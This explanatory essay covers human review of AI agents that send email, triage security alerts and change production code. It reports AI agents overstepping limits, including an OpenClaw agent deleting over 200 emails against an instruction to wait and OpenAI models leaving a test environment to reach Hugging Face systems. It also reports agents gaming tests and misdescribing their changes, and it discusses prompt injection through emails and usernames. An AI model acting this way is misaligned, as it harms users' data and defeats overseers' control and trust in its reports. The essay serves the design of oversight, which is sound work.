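An email agent can have three powers: drafting a message, sending it, and changing the mailbox, for example by deleting messages or setting rules for future ones. A draft does almost no harm while it sits in the drafts folder. Sending is usually irreversible, because the recipient then has a copy. Mailbox changes vary widely in how much harm they can do. A wrong label can be removed in a second, but a rule that forwards every message from the bank to an outside address will keep leaking mail until somebody notices it.

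### Three powers in one connection

Products often combine the powers to draft, send and manage email. Anthropic's *Gmail*, the directory page for the software that connects Claude to a Gmail account, lists tools for drafting, sending, replying to and forwarding messages, moving them to the trash, and creating filters, which are rules that Gmail applies to incoming mail.

Gmail's permissions don't separate drafting from sending. Google describes the permission an app needs to write drafts as "Manage drafts and send emails", and no permission on its list covers drafts alone. So someone who wants an agent that only drafts must rely on the software that connects the agent to Gmail to leave out the ability to send.

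In November 2026, Google released servers through which agents can use Gmail and other Google services. Its announcement, *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026), describes built-in user confirmations, activity logs and controls for administrators. Two days later, Smith (2026) reported in *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers* that most agents could use the Gmail server to create drafts and move mail to the trash, but only selected partners could use it to send, reply or forward.

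An agent limited in this way cannot send a message through the server, whatever text its model produces. But the limit does not cover Gmail's older API, which can still send mail. Google relies on its terms of service to keep agents off that API from February 2027. Limits can also change quickly. The day after Smith's article, *Google documents seven new Gmail MCP operations* (Kowalski, 2026) reported that Google's documentation now covered sending, replying, forwarding and four mailbox tools.

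The natural point for approval is just before sending, when the user can see the recipient, text and attachments together and can still discard the message. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* explains that, outside auto mode, Claude asks by default before it sends, replies to or forwards an email. In auto mode, now the default in most Claude apps on several plans, Claude can send a message without the user seeing it unless an automated check flags it or the user's organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check "can miss risky actions". Users who want to approve every message can switch to Manual mode or, where the option exists, set the sending tool to "Always ask".

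Approving each email before the agent sends it works well for someone who handles 20 messages a day and knows the people they write to. Reading 20 drafts at a minute each takes 20 minutes, but reading 400 would take nearly seven hours, and the approver would probably start skimming long before the end.

Correcting a draft also takes more effort than sending it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people doing an annotation task with AI suggestions were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. A busy approver who finds a doubtful sentence in an email faces a similar choice between looking up the facts and clicking "send".

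### What to check before sending

An accurate message can still do harm if it goes to the wrong people. *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* (Heaton, 2026) recounts what happened to Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company. Mac gave a personal agent read-only access to his bank accounts and told it to report only to a private group chat named "My Personal Exec Team". The agent instead posted his balance, savings and biggest expenses to "Exec-team", a channel in his company's Slack.

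Read-only access protected Mac's money but not his privacy, because all his agents shared the same connections, including the one to Slack. An approval request that showed only the channel's name might not have helped, since the two names are so similar. A line identifying it as a company channel and giving the number of employees who could read it would have been much harder to miss.

The table divides the work of checking a message between software and a person.

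| | Software can check | A person should judge |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Whether the address is new, external or different from the one on file | Whether this person should receive the message |
| Attachments | Whether the file is there, is the latest version and contains card or account numbers | Whether the recipient is entitled to what it contains |
| Facts | Whether names, dates and amounts match the records | Whether the message leaves out something important |
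| Promises | Whether the text mentions a refund, discount or deadline | Whether the organisation can and should keep the promise |
| Tone | Length, spelling and offensive words | Whether the wording suits this reader on this occasion |

Software is better than human reviewers at exact comparisons because it checks the four hundredth account number as accurately as the first. But it needs the right record to compare against, and a message can pass these checks and still be unacceptable. The file of raw invoice rows described earlier, for example, had an approved recipient and an ordinary name.

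According to Smith, most agents using Google's server could not edit a draft they had already created, so to correct one they had to write a second and leave the first in the folder. A user in a hurry could send the wrong draft.

### How doctors use AI drafts

Much of the research on people reviewing AI drafts comes from medicine, where hospitals use AI to draft replies to patients' messages. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,570 messages to Stanford Health Care, each with an AI draft and the reply that a clinician sent. The clinicians used only 132 of the drafts, about 8 per cent. An AI checker found an average of 0.27 errors in each draft they used and 0.69 in each draft they didn't.

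Clinicians seldom used drafts that greeted the patient by the wrong name, included another patient's data or failed to answer the whole question. However, some subtler errors were slightly more common in the drafts they used, such as failing to direct a patient to more urgent care or leaving out advice on what to do if symptoms got worse. Missing advice is harder to notice than a wrong name because the clinician has to think of what should be there.

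This second finding is tentative. The used drafts contained only 36 errors, and the largest of these increases was 1.1 percentage points, so each increase could reflect just one or two errors.

The figures also do not measure how often clinicians caught errors in the drafts. The researchers did not plant any errors, and a clinician who wrote a reply from scratch may never have read the draft. Clinicians who did use a draft may have corrected its mistakes before sending it.

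The AI checker was also unreliable. A physician reviewed 100 of the same messages, and the checker's list of errors matched the physician's exactly for only half of them. The physician found more faults in clinical reasoning, while the checker reported more in communication and often called straightforward instructions ambiguous. It also tended to miss breaches of the clinic's working procedures, some of which staff know but have never written down. Most offices have unwritten rules like these, and an AI checker won't catch an email that breaks one, for example by quoting a delivery date to a certain customer before anyone has rung the warehouse.

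Careful human review can remove many errors. *For the record*, a review of AI in clinical documentation, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent after people checked notes produced by speech recognition. It too reports that omissions are especially hard to spot. In simulations, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each AI-drafted note. Most emails are shorter than a clinical note, but at that pace editing 100 drafts would take seven and a half hours.

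Reviewing drafts this carefully can use up the time they were supposed to save. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that, in real hospital trials, clinicians used few of the drafts, had to edit nearly all of those they used, and did not consistently save time. A larger 2026 analysis, led by researchers at Dartmouth, covered more than 146,000 conversations between patients and primary-care clinicians and found that drafts could even add editing work, according to *AI drafts for patient portal replies may increase primary care clinician editing*. Sarah Preum, one of the researchers, said that AI cannot think like a doctor, even though it can sound like one.

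An office can use these results as a rough benchmark. If clinicians need to edit almost every draft, an approver who sends hundreds of similar drafts unchanged is probably not reading them closely. Newer models may well write drafts that need fewer corrections, which would make a high rate of unedited messages less suspicious. But the remaining errors would be easier to overlook because they would be rarer.

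### The agent that deleted an inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, used an OpenClaw agent to help sort her email. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to." The agent had performed well for weeks on a test inbox. When Yue connected it to her larger main inbox, it deleted more than 200 emails without waiting for her approval.

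Yue's screenshot shows her asking the agent what it was doing while it continued to run commands. One command, labelled "Nuclear option", was meant to trash every inbox message from before 15 February that was not on a keep list. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," Yue wrote in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces on his blog. She had to run to the computer hosting the agent and shut it down there.

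Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* attributes the failure to context compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the agent's software replaces earlier text with a shorter version. In Yue's case, the shorter version left out her instruction to wait. The test inbox may have been too small to trigger compaction, in which case weeks of good results there were little evidence of how the agent would behave in the main inbox.

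Yue's instruction worked only as long as it was in the model's context and the model followed it. If the software had required approval before every deletion, it would have paused at the first one even if the model no longer had the instruction. Prompt injection may also lead a model to disregard its instructions, but the software would still wait for the user's approval.

The restriction has to cover every way of deleting mail. OpenClaw was running commands in a terminal, so blocking one delete command might have left it able to use another. It would be safer to give the agent an account connection that cannot delete. The agent could label messages "to delete", and the user could then review them and delete them all at once.

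Even an enforced approval could become a formality if Yue had to answer 200 separate requests. One request that grouped the messages by sender, gave the total and let her open any of them would be easier to judge. A mistake should also be recoverable. An app needs Google's broadest Gmail permission to delete messages permanently without first putting them in the trash, so a user who withholds that permission has time to recover deleted messages.

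Filters and forwarding rules need approval every time, because one click affects messages that have not arrived yet. The approval request could list the messages from last month that the rule would have caught. The user could then notice, for example, that a rule meant to archive newsletters would also have archived three letters from the tax office.

Yue's case shows that an agent can follow an instruction for weeks and then stop without warning. It is a single incident, known mainly from her own account, and it doesn't indicate how often agents lose such instructions.

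### Review rules for one office

Suppose an agent at the train ticket company drafts 300 messages a day. About 200 are routine internal replies, 90 go to customers, and 10 commit the company to something, such as a large refund or a price for a group booking. Once a week, the company also sends a mailing to 40,000 customers. A reviewer who spent a minute on each of the 300 daily messages would need five hours, and would give the group booking price no more attention than a reply about a meeting room.

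The agent can send routine internal replies without approval, because a colleague who receives a wrong meeting time can ask about it and the message never leaves the company. The software should allow this only if every recipient is an employee, there is no attachment and nobody outside the company has written in the thread. Otherwise, a prompt injection in a customer's email could spread to the staff as a message from a trusted colleague. A manager can check 15 of these replies a day, chosen at random. If 1 per cent contain a mistake that the manager would recognise, the manager has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one within 20 working days.

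For messages to customers, the approval rule should depend on where the content comes from. If 60 of the 90 messages only confirm a departure time or a booking reference, software can copy those details from the booking, send them to the address on it and leave out any text the agent has added. An employee should approve each of the other 30 with the customer's record open, because answering a complaint or an unusual question requires judgment about what the customer needs to know. At two minutes per message, these 30 approvals take an hour.

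Messages that commit the company should go to someone who could have made the same promise without the agent. A customer service assistant may write well but have no authority to agree a price for 200 passengers. The approver should see the promise highlighted, along with the relevant contract or refund policy. Reviewing these 10 messages for six minutes each takes another hour. With the manager's sample, daily review would take about two and a quarter hours instead of five, and the riskiest messages would get six times as much attention.

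The software should sort messages by facts it can verify, such as the recipients and any amounts of money, because an agent that has misunderstood a message may also put it in the wrong category. If the category is unclear, a person should read the message. Some promises contain no figures, so the manager should also check the sampled messages for commitments the software missed.

A mistake in the text of the weekly mailing reaches 40,000 people, and nobody can read 40,000 personalised copies. Two people should approve the text, the rule that selects the recipients and the number of people it selects. If a mailing is about a cancelled train with 600 passengers, a list of 40,000 is obviously wrong. Software can check every copy for empty fields and mismatched names, while a person reads a few dozen, including some for customers with unusual bookings. The company can then send the first 500,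 wait an hour for complaints, and send the rest if nothing has gone wrong.

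## Security alerts: closing a case and taking action

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers, networks and accounts for attacks. Its software checks activity records against detection rules and raises an alert when something matches, such as ten failed logins in a minute. An analyst then closes the alert as harmless or escalates it for a fuller investigation. If an attack is real, the team tries to contain it, for example by isolating a computer from the network or disabling an account. AI agents now do some of this work.

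### Why most alerts are harmless

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed four years of network alerts, from 2018 to 2022, at a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. The centre's software raised between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and only about 0.01 per cent were associated with successful attacks. If all nine members of the security team had worked every day and shared 24,000 alerts equally, each would have had about 11 seconds per alert in an eight-hour shift.

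In many cases the detection rule had worked as intended. About 49 per cent of the alerts were benign triggers, where a rule correctly matches an event that has a legitimate explanation, such as the use of an outdated version of Java that the organisation knowingly keeps for an old system. At least another 27 per cent came from failed attacks. These figures cover network alerts at one research centre, parts of which are deliberately open to outsiders, so a bank's figures could be quite different.

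*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) studied how analysts see false alarms. According to Yang and colleagues, those analysts commonly blamed most false alarms on benign triggers. The study was qualitative, so the percentage in its title is not a count of alerts.

Benign triggers are difficult for an agent because the explanation is often not in the alert. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people who work in security operations. One manager's language model kept flagging the nightly backups, because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft. To close that alert correctly, an agent needs to know the backup schedule and check that the data went to the backup server, because an attacker could steal data during the same hours.

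### The decision that nobody has to approve

Official guidance focuses on approval for actions that change something. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) recommends human approval for "high impact or state-changing actions" and says agents should act alone only if the action is narrow, approved in advance and reversible. NCSC-NZ, New Zealand's cybersecurity agency, lists itself and its Canadian and British counterparts as co-authors.

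Isolating a laptop clearly falls under this advice. Its user will notice within minutes and call for help, and an administrator can usually reconnect it. Closing an alert has no visible effect, so an organisation can easily leave it off the list of actions that need approval. But if the alert was real, the attacker carries on and nobody has a reason to look at the case again. An agent may close thousands of alerts a day.

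In the guidance's example of a security operations centre, the organisation gradually gains confidence in an AI system's ability to suppress false alarms, but the example doesn't include anyone checking the alerts the system suppressed. Elsewhere, the agencies recommend testing such tools in the organisation's own environment and monitoring their accuracy, which could include checking closed alerts.

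Six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States were more cautious in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They say the system's designers or operators, rather than the agent, should classify actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and then decide when an action needs human approval. In uncertain cases, the agent should stop and escalate.

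By those criteria, closing an alert about an administrator's account can be a high-impact action, even though it takes one click. The six agencies also want a person to approve any request to delete logs, which helps preserve the evidence needed to re-examine closed alerts.

In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the call for approval points after OpenAI models left their test environment and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers. The models had been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, with their usual safeguards switched off. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that interim advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also covers the ability to halt an agent quickly.

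### How 99 per cent accuracy can hide most attacks

Suppose a company receives 10,000 alerts a day, of which 10 are real attacks. That is ten times the share Yang and colleagues found. The table compares two agents with the same accuracy and a third that closes every alert.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Closes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attacks escalated | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Real attacks closed | 8 | 0 | 10 |
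| Harmless alerts escalated | 92 | 100 | 0 |
| Total errors | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| **Overall accuracy** | **99.0%** | **99.0%** | **99.9%** |

Agents A and B both classify 9,900 of 10,000 alerts correctly, but A misses 80 per cent of the attacks and B misses none. The agent that closes every alert has the highest accuracy of the three. A buyer therefore needs the vendor to report both the share of real attacks and the share of harmless alerts that the agent escalates.

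The second figure matters because there are so many harmless alerts. An agent that caught every attack but escalated 5 per cent of the harmless alerts would send analysts about 500 false alarms a day along with the 10 real attacks. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) credits the researcher Axelsson with formalising this base-rate problem and says that, two decades later, it is a main cause of alert fatigue.

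Random checks would be slow to reveal that Agent A misses attacks. It closes 9,906 alerts a day, including eight for real attacks. If analysts re-examined 300 of these closures at random, they would need 25 hours at five minutes per alert, and the sample would have only a 22 per cent chance of including any of the eight. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, they would need to re-examine about 3,100 of the day's closures.

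The analysts could instead combine several days' results. At 300 checks a day, the combined sample would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missed attack after 13 days, by which time Agent A would have closed 104 attacks. A sample with no missed attacks on any one day would mean very little, since even the agent that closes everything would produce one on 74 per cent of days.

### What studies of AI triage have found

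*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) summarises a study in which 45 analysts sent 3,090 queries to language models over ten months. The analysts mostly wanted help interpreting technical data and improving their writing, and they made the decisions themselves.

Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent examines suspicious emails that employees report and closes the ones it judges harmless, so analysts never review them. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested how analysts would have handled those emails. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent.

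The trial randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to three groups, and each analyst judged 25 emails. One group saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, while a control group worked without them. The agent had made no mistakes on the original collection of 93 emails, so Bono introduced errors by attaching false verdicts to some emails. When the agent called a malicious email harmless, analysts who saw that verdict missed the email 46 per cent of the time. The control group missed such emails 17 per cent of the time.

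The verdicts also helped analysts, who cleared 86 per cent of the emails that the agent rightly called harmless, compared with 65 per cent in the control group. Some of the difference in missed attacks may also be due to the order of the emails, because analysts with the agent's help saw those it had flagged before the others. A third group saw the emails in the same order without the verdicts, but Bono does not report how often it missed the planted errors.

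Bono concludes that analysts should not review the emails the agent closes, because they would usually agree with it. Skipping those emails accounts for 83 per cent of the main productivity gain, a 6.5-fold increase in malicious emails found per minute. But the control group caught 83 per cent of the emails on which the agent's verdict was wrong. The results therefore support hiding the verdict from reviewers more strongly than they support ending review.

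The 6.5-fold figure also assumes a perfect agent. Bono says a detection rate of 80 per cent is close to what Microsoft has measured internally on large samples. At that rate, the agent would close one in five malicious emails with nobody checking. The control group's overall detection rate was 79 per cent, so the agent might do no worse than busy analysts, but its users would still need a way to find the emails it missed.

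Agents have a harder task when they must find the evidence themselves. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five agent designs on 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack scenario, 225 of them related to the attack. The agents could search the surrounding records before deciding. Each design closed at least 40.4 per cent of the attack alerts, though all five used GPT-4.1, a model well behind the best available in 2026.

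The agents often treated an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless. One design closed 98.6 per cent of alerts for real attacks when its searches found nothing, but 30.3 per cent when at least one search returned a record. Across the five designs, attacks made up 18 per cent of the alerts that agents closed after finding nothing, the same share as among all alerts. These closures were therefore no more reliable than closing alerts at random.

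Agents' verdicts became less accurate when the agents were asked to review them. In one design, the review corrected 16 mistakes but turned 79 correct verdicts into wrong ones. The agents also searched about as much before closing an alert as before escalating it, even though closing an alert usually ends the investigation.

The researchers then built a system that requires stronger evidence to close a case. One agent gathers evidence and proposes a verdict, another challenges it without seeing the first agent's private reasoning, and a third decides or asks for more evidence. With the same model, this system missed only 3.1 per cent of the attack alerts. It sent 230 alerts, 18.4 per cent of the total, to analysts, and the reported figures imply that only about 12 of them were harmless.

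If those rates held in the 10,000-alert example, analysts would receive alerts for nearly all 10 attacks, along with about 117 false alarms. The system's overall accuracy would be 98.8 per cent, slightly lower than Agent A's, but it would be far more useful.

Performance in real use could be much worse. The researchers designed the system after studying failures on the same alerts, and the data set contained an unusually easy pattern. Two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones, whereas on a real website ordinary visitors cause such errors too. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught two more attack alerts than the new system did, with no false alarms.

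In *SIR-Bench* (2026), another agent caught 97.1 per cent of 475 real incidents but also raised false alarms on 85 of 319 harmless cases. At that false-alarm rate, it would escalate about 2,660 harmless alerts a day in the 10,000-alert example. Some other results are based on very little data. For example, a triage agent in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) achieved a perfect score on six artificial alerts.

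### Checking what the agent closes

An organisation can still find common mistakes, such as an agent misunderstanding a new backup system, by re-reviewing a random sample of closed cases with the agent's verdict hidden. Reviewers can also take extra samples from the riskiest closures, including those where the agent's searches returned nothing. They still need the random sample, because an agent can also close the case on a real attack after finding plenty of misleading evidence.

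Inserting known attacks reveals low detection rates much faster. Suppose a company adds 20 test attacks to its alerts in a week. Agent A, which catches one attack in five, would probably close about 16 of them and would have about a 1 per cent chance of catching nine or more. Both the alerts and the records for the test attacks should resemble those of real attacks, since the agent may search both.

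An agent may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested, a risk the six agencies mention in their guidance. A team can reduce that risk by varying the tests and using ordinary account names and working hours.

Some types of alert should always reach a person, whatever the agent concludes. These might include changes to administrator accounts, deleted backups and attempts to switch off logging. If 100 of 10,000 alerts were of these types, one analyst spending five minutes on each would need about eight hours, or a full working day. The list of types has to stay short, or the analyst will have too many alerts to read carefully and will start skimming.

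The software should apply this rule before the agent reads the alert, so that a prompt injection cannot stop the case from reaching a person. For example, an attacker might try to log in with a username that contains instructions to close the case.

### When to isolate a computer

The main problem with requiring approval for containment is delay. Yang and colleagues describe an attacker who found a way into a database server at 3.42 one morning in November 2021. By 3.44 the attacker had downloaded three files to it, at least one of them malicious. The attacker then used the server to scan at least 250 outside computers and make 1,069 login attempts. To prevent the download, somebody would have had to wake up and approve containment within two minutes.

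The centre had already automated one narrow kind of containment. Since 2020, a special router had blocked the network addresses associated with some alerts without human approval.

People interviewed by Thurner and colleagues disagreed about automating responses to alerts. One analyst thought it was too risky. Another argued that delay was more dangerous than a mistake, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. A manager warned that isolating a critical server or blocking a legitimate partner would disrupt the business.

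Both views can be right about different systems. Suppose a person takes 20 minutes to answer an approval request. Isolating a system immediately, and letting the person reverse it later, has the lower expected cost if:

p × D > (1 − p) × B

Here p is the chance that the attack is real, D is the damage an attacker would do in those 20 minutes, and B is the cost of wrongly isolating the system for the same time. For an employee's laptop, D might be $10,000 and B $30, so the agent should isolate it even if the chance of a real attack is only 0.3 per cent.

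For the train ticket company's booking server, D might be $40,000 and B $50,000, because no customer could buy a ticket during the outage. Immediate isolation would be worthwhile only if the chance of a real attack were above 56 per cent. An administrator can reconnect the server, but the company will still have lost the customers who went elsewhere.

This comparison assumes that the person always gives the right answer. In Bono's trial, analysts who saw the agent's verdict accepted 54 per cent of its planted false alarms. The control group judged 48 per cent of the same emails malicious, so the verdict made little difference, but both results show that people would be an imperfect safeguard against unnecessary containment. The approval request for the booking server should therefore include what depends on the server and what an outage would cost, as well as the evidence of an attack.

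The agent can often do something less drastic while it waits. It might block the suspicious account or one outside address while the server keeps selling tickets. The company should also decide in advance what the agent may do if nobody answers.

Even low-impact, reversible actions need a limit. If an agent can isolate any number of laptops without approval, a faulty detection rule could disconnect the whole office, and an attacker might do the same by triggering false alerts. The company could let the agent isolate five laptops an hour and require approval for more.

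### Are human analysts any better?

One objection to all this checking is that tired analysts already close alerts without reading them, since 11 seconds per alert leaves them little choice. Yang and colleagues cite the data breach at the American retailer Target, where security software raised alerts before the attack but the team did not act on them.

Even careful analysts may struggle to explain their decisions. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), 12 employees of one security operations centre judged real alarms from their own workplace. They were right 83 per cent of the time but could seldom justify their answers correctly. The study was small, but it suggests that asking analysts to write a reason for every closure would not prove that they understood the case.

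An agent that searches the records for every alert could therefore be an improvement. Requiring an analyst to approve each alert it closes would mostly be a formality, given how often Bono's analysts accepted a wrong "harmless" verdict.

However, an agent's mistakes may be easier to exploit. Nine analysts have different habits and blind spots, but one agent may make the same mistake on every similar alert, so an attacker who finds a way past it can use that method repeatedly. An alert the agent closes with a fluent explanation can also look fully investigated when it wasn't, whereas an unread alert in a queue is obviously unfinished. The record should therefore show whether a person read the alert.

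Several of the people Thurner and colleagues interviewed worried that human checks would gradually disappear. One manager described staff who see that the tool works, "skip the review, because it's easier", and then keep skipping it. Most interviewees preferred AI that raises false alarms to AI that misses threats, which is sensible only while analysts have time to read the alerts.

A company can compare its agent with its analysts on its own alerts by giving both the same planted attacks while the analysts handle their normal workload. If the agent catches more, it can close most alerts alone. The analysts can then use the time saved for blind re-review and for the types of alert that always go to a person.

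## Production code: what diffs and tests can show

A code change is easier to review late than an email or a closed security alert. When an agent changes a website's code, it normally works on a copy, and customers keep using the old version until somebody merges and releases the change. A reviewer can therefore wait until the agent has finished and still stop a faulty change before it reaches any customers.

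### Why late review suits code

Programmers keep a project in a repository, which stores each saved version of its files. An agent asked to correct the ticket website's departure times starts from the latest version and saves its work separately. It may try one fix, find that it breaks the timetable page, undo it and try another. A diff shows the difference between the starting version and the final one, which is all that will affect customers.

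Reviewing the finished diff instead of each action saves a great deal of reading. The typical coding session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied had 59 actions. At 33 seconds each, approving them all would take about 32 minutes, while a reviewer might read a finished diff of a dozen lines in two or three minutes. The reviewer can also see from the complete change whether the website will take its times from the station's clock or the customer's, which might not be clear from a single edit to line 40.

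Version-control software produces a diff by comparing two sets of files, so the diff doesn't depend on the agent's account of its work. The pull request description often relies on that account, and *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), a study of the fixes that follow agents' merged pull requests, cites research showing that agents occasionally misdescribe their changes. A reviewer who reads the diff before the description is less likely to read the description's claims into the code.

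### What a diff leaves out

Late review works only if the agent's effects stayed inside the copy. If the agent changed a booking in the live database while looking for the bug, or pasted passengers' names into an outside website, the diff won't show it and rejecting the pull request won't undo it.

Other effects show up in the diff but are easy to underestimate. For example, a one-line change can upgrade a time zone library and bring in thousands of lines of code that nobody at the company has read.

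A diff also shows the changed lines and a few around them, but not the other parts of the program that rely on them. Suppose the agent corrects the displayed time by changing a function, and the refund system uses the same function to check whether a passenger cancelled before departure. The new code looks right and the website shows the right time, but a passenger in New York who cancelled an hour before departure is now told that the train had already left. Only a reviewer who knows about the refund system, or who searches for other uses of the function, will notice. Software can list those uses next to the diff.

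Reviewers therefore also need a short record of which addresses the agent contacted, which accounts it used and what data it changed outside the repository. The program that runs the agent's tools can compile this record without input from the agent. If the agent had no network access and no login to any live system, the record will be empty, and the reviewer can treat the diff as a nearly complete account of what the agent did.

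### How well people review code

The best-known figures on code review predate AI agents. In 2006, SmartBear, a company that sells review software, published an analysis of about 2,500 reviews at Cisco. Reviewers reported fewer defects per line when they read faster than roughly 500 lines an hour or when a review covered more than about 400 lines. Nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so some of the difference may reflect the code rather than the reviewers. But the pattern is what one would expect if people skim long changes.

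Agents' pull requests have given researchers far more material. Most of them use AIDev, a public collection of 932,791 agent-written pull requests from 116,211 repositories, according to *VeeReview* (2026). In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined the 33,596 submitted to fairly popular projects. About 61 per cent had no recorded review, AI agents alone had reviewed another 23 per cent, and people had visibly taken part in reviewing only 16 per cent.

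Those figures don't look like a collapse of human review when compared with how the same projects treat people's code. Duma and colleagues made that comparison for repositories that had pull requests from both agents and people.

| | Written by agents | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Reviewed only by AI | 41.0% | 34.7% |
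| Some human participation | 30.1% | 30.8% |

Human participation was almost the same in both columns, so a project's habits seem to matter more than who wrote the code. But about 26 per cent of people's comments on agents' code were commands to an agent, such as an order to fix the formatting, compared with under 2 per cent on code written by people. The researchers counted most of the remaining comments as human review, but this category included remarks as brief as "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

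The low figures may understate how much of the code people read. A maintainer, someone who looks after an open-source project, may read a change and merge it without a comment, and Duma and colleagues had to count such cases as unreviewed. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) notes that the collection also doesn't separate changes that agents submitted on their own from those that a developer requested. A developer who asked for a fix may have read it before the pull request existed. OpenAI's Codex also dominates the sample, with 65 per cent of the 33,596 pull requests by the counts in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026).

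Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) tracked 230 agent-written pull requests that public projects merged in May and early June 2026. For 44.3 per cent of them, GitHub recorded no review by a human other than the author. The median time from opening to merging ranged from 11 minutes for Codex to 4.3 hours for Cursor, but the differences between products are uncertain because the sample was spread over six agents.

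Someone reading 500 lines an hour could read about 90 lines in 11 minutes. That would cover many small fixes, and *Who Finishes the Job?* cites evidence that agents' pull requests are smaller than people's. But the time to merge also includes any wait before somebody started reading, so the reading may have been much shorter.

In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) examined individual cases to see what reviewers had contributed. Of 364 merged pull requests, 79.1 per cent were merged without any visible correction. In 7.7 per cent, the agent revised its work after a reviewer's feedback, and in another 7.7 per cent a reviewer changed the code directly. These corrections commonly concerned missing tests, the configuration of automated checks or the project's conventions, and less often whether the code did its main job.

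Like any approval record, a merge without corrections doesn't show whether anyone read the code. Rejections are almost as hard to interpret. Peralta and colleagues found a clear technical failure behind only 35.7 per cent of 353 rejected pull requests. Another 31.2 per cent were rejected for reasons such as duplicating other work or going stale, and the rest had no explanation. So between 36 and 69 per cent of the rejections could have been caught mistakes, and a company that counted them all would overstate how much its reviewers caught.

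Some evidence suggests that reviewers notice problems. Duma and colleagues cite a study in which pull requests whose descriptions didn't match their code were less likely to be accepted and took longer to merge. The evidence from after merging is more ambiguous. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites research finding that developers modify agents' code less often than people's, but when they do, they are more often correcting it than adapting it to a new need. Agents' code may have fewer faults overall, or fewer people may be looking at it.

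Human review can also stop a deliberate attack. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes how a maintainer refused a harmful contribution that an AI agent had made to an open-source project during a July 2026 test. The institute warns, however, that safety there depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. Maintainers have good reason to be wary of code from a stranger, but a developer reviewing the fiftieth change from their own agent may be less wary because the previous 49 seemed fine.

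### What a passing test proves

A test is a program that runs part of the code with a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. For the departure times, a test might create a customer in New York and a train that leaves London at 14.05, then check that the code displays 14.05. If the test passes, the code gave that answer for that customer and train on the machine that ran the test.

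Passing tests give no direct evidence about cases they don't cover, such as a customer in Kathmandu or the night when the clocks change. The 38 different offsets from universal time, 365 days and 1,440 minutes in a day make nearly 20 million combinations, and a typical project tests a few dozen. Programmers choose the cases most likely to go wrong, so a pass is much better evidence than that proportion suggests, but they can only choose cases they think of.

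A test can also be wrong about what the code should do. If an agent wrongly believes that the website should convert every departure to the customer's local time, it will write code that does so and a test that expects it. The test can't catch the mistake because it contains the same misunderstanding, so it passes, and a customer in New York reads that the 14.05 train leaves at 09.05. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people often missed errors when the checks passed.

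Maintainers look for more than working code. In research published in March 2026, four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 agent-written changes, most of which had passed the automated tests of a standard collection of real programming problems. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an agent had written each change. They would have merged only about half of the changes that passed the tests. They also accepted just 68 per cent of human-written fixes that their projects had merged years before, and the estimate of about half adjusts for this inconsistency.

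Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's standards. Others broke another part of the program or didn't fix the problem, even though they passed the tests. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the work after feedback. The newest model in the comparison dates from 2025, so current agents may well do better. Passing the tests still wouldn't show that a change should be merged, because a test suite doesn't cover everything a maintainer wants.

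Tests can be too strict as well. OpenAI warns that the tests that accompany a pull request are often written to check one particular solution, so they can reject a different solution that works equally well. An agent may therefore have a good reason to change a test.

### Keeping the agent away from its own tests

An agent that has to make a failing test pass can repair the code, but it can also change the expected result, tell the software to skip the test, or add code that returns the right answer only for that test's input. The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* reports that every frontier model AISI had tested for cheating did cheat. A company therefore can't assume that a capable model won't tamper with a test, though the finding doesn't show how often its own agent will.

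A short calculation shows what is at stake. Let w be the share of changes that are wrong, m the chance that a wrong change passes the tests, and g the chance that a sound one does. The chance that a change is wrong, given that it passed, is:

P(wrong | pass) = w × m ÷ (w × m + (1 − w) × g)

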